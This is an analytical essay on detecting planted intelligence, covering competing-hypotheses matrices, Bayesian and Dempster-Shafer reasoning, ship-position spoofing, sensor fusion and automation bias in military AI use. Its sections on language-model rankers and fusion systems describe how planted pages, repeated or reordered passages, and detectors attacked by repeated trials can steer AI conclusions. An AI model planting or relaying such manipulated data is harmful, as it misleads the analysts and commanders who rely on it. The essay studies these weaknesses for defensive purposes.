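Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a standard method meant to stop analysts from favouring one explanation in this way. Heuer (1999) describes its eight steps in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts list the possible explanations, preferably as a group, and then the evidence and assumptions that bear on them. They make a matrix with explanations across the top and evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They drop the items that don't help to separate the explanations, then try to disprove each explanation.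 Finally, they test how far the conclusion depends on a few items, report on all the explanations, and list future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

The central idea is diagnosticity, or how well an item of evidence separates the explanations. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has. Similarly, much of the evidence for a favourite explanation fits the alternatives equally well. Analysts using ACH therefore focus mainly on inconsistencies, and the explanation with the fewest is probably the most likely.

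A matrix for Norvane might look like this, with a plus for consistent and a minus for inconsistent:

| Evidence | Missile parts | Ordinary cargo | Ordinary cargo, planted story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs document | + | − | + |
| News item | + | − | + |
| Informant's account | + | − | + |
| Norvane has always shipped machinery | − | + | + |
| Number of minuses | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If the analyst leaves out the last column, missile parts rank first, with one minus against three. An adversary who planted the reports has then used the method's own rule to make the analyst reject the true explanation. Under ACH, a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject an explanation, so one good forgery can do a lot of harm, especially if it looks like hard evidence.

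Adding deception to the list of hypotheses creates the opposite problem. The hypothesis that the story was planted has no minuses in the matrix, so it ranks first, even though the analyst initially gave it only a 5 percent chance. It would also rank first if the reports were honest, because the matrix would be identical. A vague deception hypothesis fits nearly any evidence, so counting inconsistencies tends to favour it.

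The chapter partly answers both problems. It warns analysts not to reject deception just because they see no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few. They should keep it on the list until they disprove it, or at least until a systematic search for evidence of it finds none. It suggests looking at key evidence as a foreign deception planner would, and asking whether the foreign government knew about the source and what it stood to gain. It also offers two optional changes to the matrix. Analysts can add a rating of how easily somebody could have faked each item, and they can replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing the item if the explanation is true, which brings the matrix close to the Bayesian calculation.

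Under the method, the analyst also makes the final decision and treats the count of minuses as only a rough ranking. Software that adds up the minuses and displays a winner lacks that safeguard.

### An extension for deception

Stech and Elsässer (2004), of the US non-profit MITRE, went further in *Midway Revisited* and argued that ACH can make analysts easier to deceive, because it leads them to ask how likely an explanation is given the evidence, but not how often the same evidence would appear if the explanation were false.

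In one example, analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and conclude that the country is enriching uranium for weapons. (Krypton is actually a sign of reprocessing spent reactor fuel, but the logic is the same.) Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a government might release some to make its neighbours think that it has a weapons programme. Suppose the initial probability of a programme is 10 percent, and a real one would produce detectable krypton 90 percent of the time. If krypton appears only 5 percent of the time without a programme, detecting it raises the probability to 67 percent. If pipeline tests make krypton appear half the time without a programme, detecting it raises the probability to only 17 percent.

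This criticism seems fairer to the way hurried analysts may use ACH than to the method as Heuer wrote it, since he gives analysts the option of estimating probabilities that address almost the same question. Stech and Elsässer's version, ACH-CD (for "counter-deception"), requires analysts to address it. They must include explanations that involve denial or deception, then estimate the probability of each item of evidence both if an explanation is true and if it is false.

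For Norvane, the possibility of deception changes the second estimate, the chance of getting all three reports if there are no missile parts. Without a deception hypothesis, that chance is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Including one raises it to about 5.8 percent, because a planted story would usually produce all three reports. The likelihood ratio of the reports therefore falls from 64 to about 9.

Stech and Elsässer also wrote software that calculates this ratio for every observation a service might make. The results show which observations are worth collecting, which would be useless, and which a deceiver would need to hide or fake. For strategic questions, the software adds an explanation called "Other" so that the explanations cover every possibility. The slowest part is getting analysts to supply the probabilities.

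Stech and Elsässer also distinguish two kinds of deception, which helps with cases like Curveball. They call a problem with one channel "local" deception, whether the cause is a broken sensor or an agent who lies for money. "Global" deception is an adversary's coordinated effort across many channels. A single report may look the same either way, but over time local problems should form no consistent pattern, while a coordinated deception should produce the same story in every channel it reaches. The term "local deception" can mislead, since a broken sensor deceives nobody on purpose. The distinction would have been hard to apply to Norvane, where three reports are too few to show a pattern.

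### Testing the extension on Midway

Stech and Elsässer applied their method to the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when American aircraft carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet and sank four of its carriers. Japanese planners had considered three possibilities: the Americans might be surprised and then respond to the invasion of Midway, be surprised and not respond, or know about the plan and lie in wait. They discussed these one at a time and never compared all three with all the evidence. Meanwhile, American radio traffic suggested that the American carriers were still in the south-west Pacific, though the Japanese had not seen them there since 17 May.

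The paper first sorts 18 items of evidence for and against each possibility. In the ordinary ACH tally, nine items count against a surprised American response, six against no response and seven against an ambush. ACH favours the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies, so the Japanese would have expected no response, which was wrong. The ACH-CD tally is nine, eight and seven, which narrowly favours the ambush.

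The researchers then put the evidence into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a probability attached to each link. They initially gave a surprised response a 70 percent chance and an ambush 9 percent. The probability of an ambush rose to 10 percent on the evidence available in April, 70 percent in May and 98 percent by 3 June.

The researchers chose the evidence and the probabilities behind these figures 62 years later, when they knew the outcome. To raise the probability of an ambush from 9 to 98 percent, the evidence as a whole must favour an ambush over a surprised response by a factor of at least 380. Eighteen independent items that each favour an ambush by a factor of just 1.4 would be enough. An analyst in 1942 could reasonably have judged many of the items neutral, and the probability would then have risen much less. The example shows that the method can represent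 a deception. A fair test of whether it can detect one would need analysts who did not know the answer, and cases without any deception to show how often the method raises a false alarm.

The paper's most practical advice comes from R. V. Jones, a British wartime intelligence scientist, who recommended experiments that force an enemy to reveal more. The Japanese could have pretended to advance in the Coral Sea in late May to see whether American carriers were really there. The Norvane analyst could have the informant's handler ask about a crate the service has made up. If the informant claims to have seen it, the informant is probably inventing the rest of the story too.

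*Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* argues that techniques for detecting physical deception do not carry over to computer networks, where attackers can disguise which country they work for. It suggests that analysts with the most training in detecting deception may be the least suited to this work, and it supplies questions for analysts to add to an ACH exercise.

### When two sources flatly disagree

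Bayes' rule requires a probability for every explanation, including ones the analyst knows nothing about. Some fusion software avoids this with Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets evidence support a group of explanations without dividing the support among them. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* gives the example of a doctor considering four causes of jaundice. A test may suggest that the problem lies inside the liver, which supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" without favouring either. Similarly, a report that Norvane's crates are unusually heavy could support "missile parts or machinery".

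The theory combines two sources by Dempster's rule, which multiplies their degrees of belief, discards every combination in which they contradict each other, and scales up the rest to total 100 percent. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out a strange consequence, which *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh’s Example* sets out with his usual numbers. One doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1 percent. A second is 99 percent sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1 percent.

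The doctors agree only on the tumour, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 99.99 percent as contradiction and scales the tumour's weight up to 100 percent, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both doctors are completely reliable, meningitis and concussion are impossible and only the tumour remains. Bayes' rule would give the same answer from the same zeros. Milan Daniel, a computer scientist in Prague, says that people combining beliefs often misunderstand the independence of sources, their reliability and the conflict between them, among other things.

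If the sources may be wrong, the user should discount them before combining them. Suppose each doctor's opinion keeps 90 percent of its original weight and the other 10 percent goes to "don't know". Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 47 percent each and the tumour 1 percent, and leaves 5 percent undecided. Another option is to assume only that at least one of the doctors is right. That gives about 98 percent to "meningitis or concussion", which is vaguer but sensible. Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) instead explains the theory in terms of searching a database, which he thought clarified some of the disputes about it.

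The reply is mathematically correct, but it is less useful to an intelligence service. A doctor's reliability can be estimated from past patients, but an adversary may let a source report accurately for years before using it for one important lie, so its past record will make it look more reliable than it is when it matters. A single planted report that flatly contradicts an honest one could then push a fusion system towards a third explanation that neither report supports.

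The discarded 99.99 percent is the most useful number in the example because it shows that at least one source must be badly wrong. A system could display it as a warning and leave the conflict unresolved.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took that approach in its Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA) programme. It aimed to build software that would read text, images and video from conflicting and possibly deceptive sources and produce several rival accounts of an event. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated the work in three stages: extracting facts from documents, merging them into a knowledge base, and building hypotheses from it. An early scenario concerned the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Keeping rival accounts prevents the system from losing an honest report just because several planted ones contradict it. But a planted account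 can be as coherent as a true one, so somebody still has to decide between them.

### Language models as rankers

A language model can now carry out the steps of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). In a trial described by Lawfare, ChatGPT applied the method to whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. It proposed three hypotheses: that Russia would use them, that it would fight only a conventional war, and that it would use them only as a bargaining tool. It filled in a matrix of evidence, ranked the bargaining hypothesis first and listed future events to watch for. Lawfare compared the result to a first draft by an entry-level analyst.

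The second and third hypotheses overlap, because Russia could fight a conventional war while using its nuclear weapons to bargain. The list also omits the possibility that Russia arranged some of the evidence, although a government that wants to bargain with nuclear threats has a strong reason to make them look real. An analyst could ask the model to add a deception hypothesis, but would first have to suspect deception.

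Structured techniques such as ACH normally take a trained group a long time, so Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, built a more elaborate system in which a team of AI agents did the analysis. His answer, given in the title, was "Apparently Not". This was one person's weekend project, described on his blog, and a better-designed system might do better. Still, it is a reason not to assume that several agents will check one another as a group of analysts would. If the agents run on the same model and read the same planted passages, their agreement is no more independent than that of the three Norvane reports.

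A model that fills in a matrix may also invent support. It can mark every cell, and a "consistent" based on a guess looks the same as one based on a report. A designer can reduce this machine error by requiring a stored passage for each mark and checking that the passage exists. The check doesn't catch deception, because planted passages also exist.

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the reports does not affect the result, and a second copy of a report has a likelihood ratio of 1. An analyst can therefore shuffle the passages, or paste one in twice, and see whether the ranking changes. Language models often answer differently when the same passages are in a different order. If the ranking depends on order or repetition, an adversary may be able to change it without adding any new claim.

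The wording of a planted page can also affect the ranking. A page titled "Does Norvane carry missile parts?" resembles the analyst's question more closely than a genuine record of weights and container numbers does, so the search component will tend to give the model the planted page and may leave out the record. If it does, the model ranks the explanations without the evidence that could have distinguished between them.

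Designers can limit these problems by dividing the work. The language model can propose explanations and find passages, while people or a separate program record where each passage came from and estimate how likely it would be under each explanation. Ordinary code can then multiply the estimates. They would still be judgements, some of them poor, but an analyst could see that the answer for Norvane depends on a 5 percent guess about deception and try 1 percent instead.

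## Can software detect planted data?

The ranking of explanations for Norvane depended heavily on a guess about how often adversaries plant stories. That guess would matter less if software could pick out planted reports before the ranking step. Software can check where a file came from and whether anyone changed it, or compare it with past data or other channels. Ship tracking provides some of the clearest public evidence on these checks, because a satellite can sometimes show whether a ship was at its reported position.

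### Records of origin

A provenance check often relies on a digital signature. The camera or program that creates a file calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm which key signed the file and detect any later change, even to a single pixel.

A valid signature doesn't make the content true. A camera can sign an unaltered photograph of an inflatable tank, and Norvane's home government can sign a false cargo declaration. A missing signature proves little, because many genuine documents never had one. A service can still sign each item as it arrives, which would expose later tampering and help an analyst trace a sentence in a draft back to its source. Hershkovitz recommends introducing such controls when developers first assemble a dataset, not only when they deploy the system.

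AIS, the radio system that ships use to broadcast their positions, has no way to authenticate a message, according to *AIS Data Manipulation in the Illicit Global Oil Trade* (2023), a journal article about tankers carrying Russian oil. Digital signatures would help against a stranger who invents messages from the shore, but not against a captain who lies about his position, because his own transmitter would sign the false message.

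The receiver's records are harder for a deceiver to falsify. AIS signals normally reach little further than the horizon. The article estimates their range in nautical miles as 2.5 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a shore antenna at 49 metres and a ship's antenna at 25 metres, the range is 2.5 × (7 + 5), or 30 nautical miles. If a shore station receives a message that gives the ship's position as hundreds of miles away, the position is probably false.

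A position report from beyond a station's normal range may still be true, because some atmospheric conditions carry the signals much further. In March 2023 a station near Constanța, in Romania, appeared to receive a signal from a ship 450 nautical miles away. The researchers concluded that the ship was actually near Constanța, because no other station in the western Black Sea received signals from that far away that day.

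### Data unlike past data

Anomaly detection looks for data that don't fit an expected pattern. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) uses it to look for transmitters that imitate GPS satellites and so give every ship in an area a false position. The study used AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, collected between November 2024 and February 2025.

Their program predicts each ship's next position from its speed and heading. It flags a report that is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or puts the ship on land. If it flags at least 70 percent of a ship's reports over half an hour, it records an episode. It then looks for places where the episodes of different ships coincide, because a broken receiver affects one ship but a false GPS signal affects many.

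The program found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, and 31 places where they clustered. The researchers consider the evidence of false GPS signals strong in at least 22 of these, and outside reports of interference exist for 13. One cluster was in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground months later after receiving false positions. When the researchers tried limits from 2 to 10 kilometres instead of 5, the number of episodes changed by a third but all 31 clusters remained.

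False alarms were rare. In 22 busy ports with no reported interference, the program typically flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of vessels, and never more than 1 percent. But its strict rules also make it miss a lot. It ignores displacements under 5 kilometres and episodes under half an hour. It also sets aside any ship that is alone in reporting a wrong position, attributing the error to deliberate falsification or a faulty transmitter. The program is good at mapping interference, but it would not answer the analyst's question, because it would set aside a freighter whose crew falsified its position while loading for Norvane.

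A single odd track has too many possible causes to show that data was planted. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026), which used about 966 million messages from Korean coastal waters, lists interference, duplicated ship identifiers, communication faults, sensor faults and normal operation as possible causes. Real changes in traffic can also look anomalous. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, tankers began to gather off Constanța to transfer oil between ships, and much other cargo moved to inland waterways. A program that had learned normal traffic from 2021 would have flagged much of this activity, although most of the ships were reporting their true positions.

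### Checking a track against radar

Cross-checking compares a claim with evidence that the person making it would find hard to control. For ships, that evidence often comes from Sentinel-1, a European satellite mission whose radar works at night and through cloud. In the mode researchers usually use for ships, an image covers a strip 250 kilometres wide and resolves detail of about 20 metres. Software finds the bright spots that steel ships produce in the image and compares them with the positions ships were broadcasting at that moment.

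SkyTruth (2023), a group that monitors the environment from satellite images, used this method with its partner Global Fishing Watch on ships more than 80 metres long. It identified four tankers that had broadcast false tracks in the western Black Sea. One of them, the 176-metre Tivy Gold, was missing from 11 radar images that covered its broadcast positions in February, March and early April 2023. The ship did appear in images taken before, between and after the periods of false broadcasts, so the radar was able to detect it.

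An empty patch of sea shows that the stated position is false but not where the ship is. To find the ship, SkyTruth used the reception records. A station at Kerch, about 400 miles to the north-east, had picked up the false positions of the Tivy Gold and another tanker, the Ginza. Analysts searched satellite photographs of the docks within the station's range and found a ship closely resembling the Ginza at the Russian port of Taman. They had expected it to load oil, but the berth was for sunflower seed oil, and they could not confirm the cargo. A Norvane analyst could likewise know that the ship had reported a false position but not know what it had carried.

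The journal article on Russian oil describes a simpler case from September 2023. AIS showed a tanker called the Turba nearly colliding with another, the Strea, off southern Greece. A radar image taken minutes earlier showed the Strea beside a third tanker, but no sign of the Turba nearby. The Turba's broadcast position was wrong by 6 nautical miles.

Cross-checking can also help separate deliberate falsification from interference. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) reconstructs the movements of the Skipper, which the US Coast Guard boarded in December 2025. On 5 July that year, outside interference made the tanker appear to circle an Iranian oil terminal for 33 minutes. A few hours later, the crew probably began broadcasting a false track. A radar image from early the next morning showed nothing at the broadcast position, although the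 ship is 333 metres long. A tracking company told SkyTruth that the Skipper was at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal on 8 July.

These cases show that the method works, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many false tracks the researchers missed. Sentinel-1 passes over a given place only every few days, so a brief false track may fall between two images. The radar also reveals little about a ship except its position and approximate size. If a second freighter of similar length were at the position Norvane's ship was broadcasting, the image would appear to confirm the broadcast.

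### When channels fail together

Cross-checking helps because a deceiver has to fool every channel. Suppose he has a one in five chance of fooling each of three channels. If the channels fail independently, he fools all three 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But if there is also a 10 percent chance that a single action fools all of them, his chance rises to nearly 11 percent, and adding a fourth channel with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

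*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) tested this kind of defence with data from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth, England. The method, Data Fusion Cyber Resilience, uses separate detection models for AIS, radar and camera images. Each detection starts with a score between 0 and 1 from its model. The system then checks whether the other sensors also detect the object, whether the positions agree, and whether details such as the ship's size match. It adds a fixed amount to the score for each check passed and subtracts a fixed amount for each check failed.

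With an adjustment of 0.3, a false tanker's score drops from 0.4 to zero if it fails all three checks. If it fails only the size check, its score rises to 0.7. The system displays the new score and leaves the decision to the operator.

The researchers measured the system's confidence in objects that did not exist. The correct confidence score for such an object is zero, so the error is the score squared, averaged over the test scenarios.

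| Attack | Error without fusion | Error with fusion | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to create false AIS and radar contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 | 35% |
| Adversarial patch aimed at the camera model | 0.25 | 0.00 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Three false AIS or radar signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | 20% |
| Five false AIS or radar signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | 29% |

The study's abstract reports a reduction in loss of "up to 35%" for the first attack, which measures error, not the share of attacks stopped. The typical score for a false object, calculated as the square root of the error, fell only from about 0.71 to 0.57. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, cut the error more than the system did, to 0.20. Walter and colleagues reply that compression gave less consistent results, works only against this kind of attack and can erase small, distant boats.

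The pattern in the table is consistent with fusion working only when channels fail separately. The patch fooled only the camera model, and neither radar nor AIS supported the false result. In the first attack, by contrast, the system had combined the data from all three sensors into a single image before the models read it, so the attacker could fool the AIS and radar models together by altering that image. When there were several false signals, some probably appeared to confirm one another, though the study does not test this explanation and suggests that more contacts help the defence.

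In earlier testing, the team had also fooled a basic fusion system with well-placed AIS messages and a small object, such as a buoy, that gave the radar and camera something to detect. They therefore added the size check, because a buoy reflects much less radar than a tanker. The defence still depends on radar being very hard to deceive. Walter and colleagues see little practical benefit for an attacker in using an object as large as the ship it imitates. That seems right for a prankster or a thief, but a government moving missiles might consider a second freighter worth the money.

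### What a warning is worth

Suppose a fusion system receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are planted. A detector catches 80 percent of the planted reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 16 planted reports and 49 genuine ones, 65 in all. Only about one flag in four is correct, because genuine reports outnumber planted ones by 49 to 1.

The first row of the table shows this case, and the others change one assumption at a time.

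| Case | Reports flagged | Planted reports among them | Share of flags that are correct | Planted reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 planted, 80% caught, 5% false alarms | 65 | 16 | 25% | 4 |
| Only 2 planted | about 52 | 1.6 | 3% | 0.4 |
| False alarms cut to 1% | about 26 | 16 | 62% | 4 |
| Only 20% caught | 53 | 4 | 8% | 16 |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, and the results from the 22 ports suggest that a rate of 1 percent or less is possible for some kinds of data. However, those figures are for ships rather than documents, and the strict rules used to produce them miss many kinds of falsehood. Freight documents are also much less regular than the movement of a large ship, which cannot turn or accelerate quickly.

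The service doesn't know how many reports are planted, so it cannot know which row applies. If analysts check the flagged reports and find that one in 30 was planted, adversaries may be planting very few reports, or the detector may be missing most of them. To find out which, analysts also have to check a sample of the reports that the detector did not flag.

### When the deceiver knows the test

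The last row of the table could describe a deceiver who has adapted to the detector. Raymaker and colleagues publish their thresholds and acknowledge that interference could escape notice by staying within plausible limits, as a false track that looks like ordinary sailing would. JPEG compression has a similar weakness as a defence, because in 2017 other researchers made deceptive images that survived it. The Plymouth attackers designed their altered images to fool the separate AIS and radar models, not the combined score, so the 35 percent reduction does not show how the defence would perform against someone who had studied it.

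Forged media allow even more attempts. Suppose a forger can run the detector, and each version of a fake photograph has a 20 percent chance of passing. If he makes ten versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Keeping the detector secret makes this harder, but in the RAND experiment on military AI, an attacker could do nearly as well with a substitute model he had built.

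Detecting AI-generated media is also a narrower task than detecting deception, because the software estimates only whether a machine made the file. It would pass a human liar's statement and might flag an honest report that a translator had produced with AI.

Planted text is harder to detect when it contains nothing unusual. Hershkovitz judges that screening tools struggle with poisoned samples designed to look valid, and that audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small, well-placed distortions. A plain statement that Norvane ships gearboxes contains no strange trigger phrase or gibberish. Software could flag it only by finding out who published it or comparing it with evidence about the cargo.

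### Why a weak filter may still be worth having

A detector can save a great deal of work even if about three out of four reports it flags are genuine. An analyst with time to check 65 of the 1,000 reports would find an average of 1.3 planted ones by choosing at random, but 16 by checking the 65 that the detector flagged. Finding 16 at random would mean reading about 800 reports. SkyTruth's work on the Black Sea tankers similarly used software to pick out ships that kept failing to appear on radar, and people then examined reception records and photographs of docks.

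This benefit depends on what happens to a flagged report. If the system deletes it, the service loses 49 honest reports along with 16 planted ones, and the informant's true account of missile parts could be among the 49. If the system instead runs a second check on the 65 flagged reports, and that check is as accurate as the first but errs independently, about 13 planted reports and 2 honest ones will remain flagged. About 84 percent of the remaining flags will then be correct, but the second check will also have cleared three planted reports that the first had caught.

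Filters also make deception harder. If a story needs three planted reports, all three have to get past the filter, so the forger must put more work into each one. If the service catches one, it can recheck everything else from the same source.

Walter and colleagues defend their system on similar grounds. They aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, and do not claim that the system is unhackable. This argument works well for a tanker owner who wants to avoid sanctions, because he will stop when the deception costs more than the cargo earns. But a government hiding a weapons programme can afford much more, and may need the deception to last only until the ship has unloaded.

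## Why do people accept false machine conclusions?

Even when a planted report gets past the filters, an analyst, a reviewer or a commander usually reads the machine's conclusion before anyone acts on it, and any of them could reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to distrust a machine's answer even when it is sound.

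Accepting a system's conclusion without checking it is often reasonable. Suppose a system is right about 95 percent of freight companies, and a proper check takes half an hour. An analyst who receives 40 conclusions a day would need 20 hours to check them all, and would find two errors on average. After a few months, the analyst has good reason to trust the system on ordinary companies. But that record is weak evidence about Norvane, where somebody may be trying to deceive the system.

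### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

In the Indian Express's retelling, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest, using intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot drew on intercepted signals and public information and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report. Forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when more experienced analysts checked the underlying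 information and found the mistake.

All of CNN's sources for the episode are anonymous. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four of them said the military moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two described the boarding teams and the aircraft. One said the report "almost started a war", a claim that depends on what China would have done. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. In the only official response to have appeared, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

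These accounts describe a machine error that people nearly acted on, and none mentions deception. But planted data could have spread the same way. Shippers supply the details on a manifest, and anyone can publish a web page about a ship. An adversary who wanted to provoke a boarding would have needed to influence only the chatbot's first answer, because the analyst, the drafting software and the military's own distribution list would then have passed it on.

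The retellings differ on a detail that affects this risk. The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave the chatbot both the secret and the public material, while Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, quoting CNN, reports that the chatbot combined the two. If the analyst chose the public material, a planted page would have had to fool the analyst first, but if the chatbot searched for the material itself, the page could have reached it directly.

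The check that stopped the operation would also work less well against deception. The experienced analysts found the error by comparing the report with its source, which evidently did not support it. If somebody had falsified the manifest, the report would have matched its source, and the analysts would have needed evidence that the shipper did not control, such as an inspection at an earlier port.

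### How caveats disappear

Suppose the Norvane informant tells his handler that he saw some long crates, and that a dock worker thought they held missile parts. A first summary might read "An informant reports that Norvane may be carrying missile parts". A summary of that summary might read "Reporting indicates that Norvane is carrying missile parts". A third might just list Norvane among the companies that carry them. Nobody has invented a fact, but the list doesn't show that the claim came from a dock worker or that it was uncertain.

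If a caveat has an 80 percent chance of surviving each round of summarising, it has only a 41 percent chance of surviving four rounds (0.8⁴). Real losses are probably less random, because a writer who has to shorten a paragraph keeps the main claim and cuts the qualifications. Software trained to write short summaries is likely to do the same.

Uncertainty can also get lost when a summary combines two claims. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that an entry on a manifest refers to a particular alloy and, if it does, a 70 percent chance that the buyer wants the alloy for missiles. An analyst could fairly write "probably" beside each claim. The chance that both are true is 49 percent, yet the summary is likely to read "the buyer probably wants the alloy for missiles."

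Human analysts lost caveats long before chatbots. In the Curveball affair, the notice that one supporting source was a fabricator never reached the report that relied on him. Software makes it practical to summarise information more times, and leaves less time between summaries for somebody to remember the original. In the Chinese ship case, AI processed the information at least twice before any commander read it. Nobody outside the military can tell whether the second step removed a caveat, because the published accounts do not show whether the chatbot's first answer contained one.

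In the second step, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst used AI to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They had some reason to trust the format. Such a report used to take a person hours to write, so the layout was indirect evidence that somebody had read the sources and thought about them. A language model can produce the same layout in seconds without any of that work. The officials discovered only on closer inspection that AI had helped to write the report, and a label on the first page might have made them look sooner.

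Pfaff recommends a label of this kind in her June 2026 essay. She wants analysts to separate the machine's contributions from their own and to describe the prompts they used. Before any report exists, a generative model can suggest how to frame a problem and which options to consider, and it can do so again at every later stage. Pfaff therefore calls it a co-author of the analyst's reasoning, and fears that analysts will stop interpreting the evidence themselves and instead choose between the machine's versions of it.

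Relying on a model's list of explanations would leave an analyst seriously vulnerable to deception. If the list leaves out deception, the analyst can check every explanation on it conscientiously and never ask whether somebody planted the reports.

Pfaff's essay presents an argument rather than an experiment, and some of its support is thin. She writes that AI cannot think and that asking a language model will produce the same answer, though a model's description of itself mostly reflects its training. But her point about framing holds whether or not the model thinks, because a short list of explanations narrows the analyst's attention.

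She also expects junior analysts to learn less if AI replaces some of their back-and-forth with mentors. The ship episode makes this worry more concrete, because experienced analysts caught the mistake. Her recommendation to use several models together with human judgement should help with errors that only one model makes, but it would help less against a planted page that all the models read.

### The school in Minab

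On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and American target records still listed it as a military site.

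The target record was out of date, and Iran had not disguised anything. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* notes that satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance. An image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

At least one American analyst had noticed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also based on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the analyst entered a remark in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to develop its targets. Other people reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input.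 Its replacement is years behind schedule.

In Minab, a knowledge graph that drew on both systems might have shown the remark alongside the target. But connecting more data also gives a chatbot more material to misread and an adversary more places to plant false information. In the ship case, software combined sources and drew a false conclusion from them.

AI's part in the strike is less clear. Nothing in these accounts suggests that software mistook the school for a naval base, since the wrong label was years old. But officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, the targeting platform, and had expected Maven to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence about each target. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company was not responsible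 for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault.

The two statements are compatible. Maven may have worked exactly as Palantir designed it while people relied on it for a check it did not perform. Automation bias in this case would mean that the staff assumed the record was current because no warning appeared.

These findings also come from unnamed officials. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. The officials say it has been nearly complete for months, but the department has published nothing. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to the defence secretary have told some staff that they intend to withhold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest.

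### What the experiments measured

Incidents show that over-reliance happens, but not how often. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tried to measure it in a survey experiment published in 2024. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military identification task and varied the advice they received from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

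That pattern is a reason to worry about short training courses, which may move staff from the first group to the second. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries. The cadets were better at judging when to trust algorithmic advice and when to doubt it. According to the paper, this suggests that military education and exposure to AI can shape how officers use such systems.

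The comparison can't separate the effects of education from those of selection. The academy selects its cadets, who also chose to join the army, so they may have differed from the public before their first class. Cadets are also students, while a working analyst may have a commander waiting for an answer. The study describes its findings as limited. Both experiments concerned trust in an algorithm's advice, so they provide little evidence about how people respond when an opponent has deliberately made that advice wrong.

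In a late-2025 NATO experiment, war planners set accurate reports aside and ordered military action because of a fabricated news video. Reality Defender made the video and played the opponent. Biometric Update reports that NATO's Allied Command Transformation and communications agency ran the exercise. The planners had to distinguish "Good AI", meaning trusted analytical tools and data streams, from "Bad AI", which included the video and hostile analytical tools.

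Reality Defender's account leaves out most of the information needed to judge the result, including the number of participants, how many of them ignored the accurate reports, and how often. It also describes no control group. If planners who never saw the video had ordered the same attack, the video would have made no difference. If a second group had been just as ready to follow a genuine video that contradicted some written reports, the experiment would have shown that planners prefer footage to text, whether or not the footage is fake.

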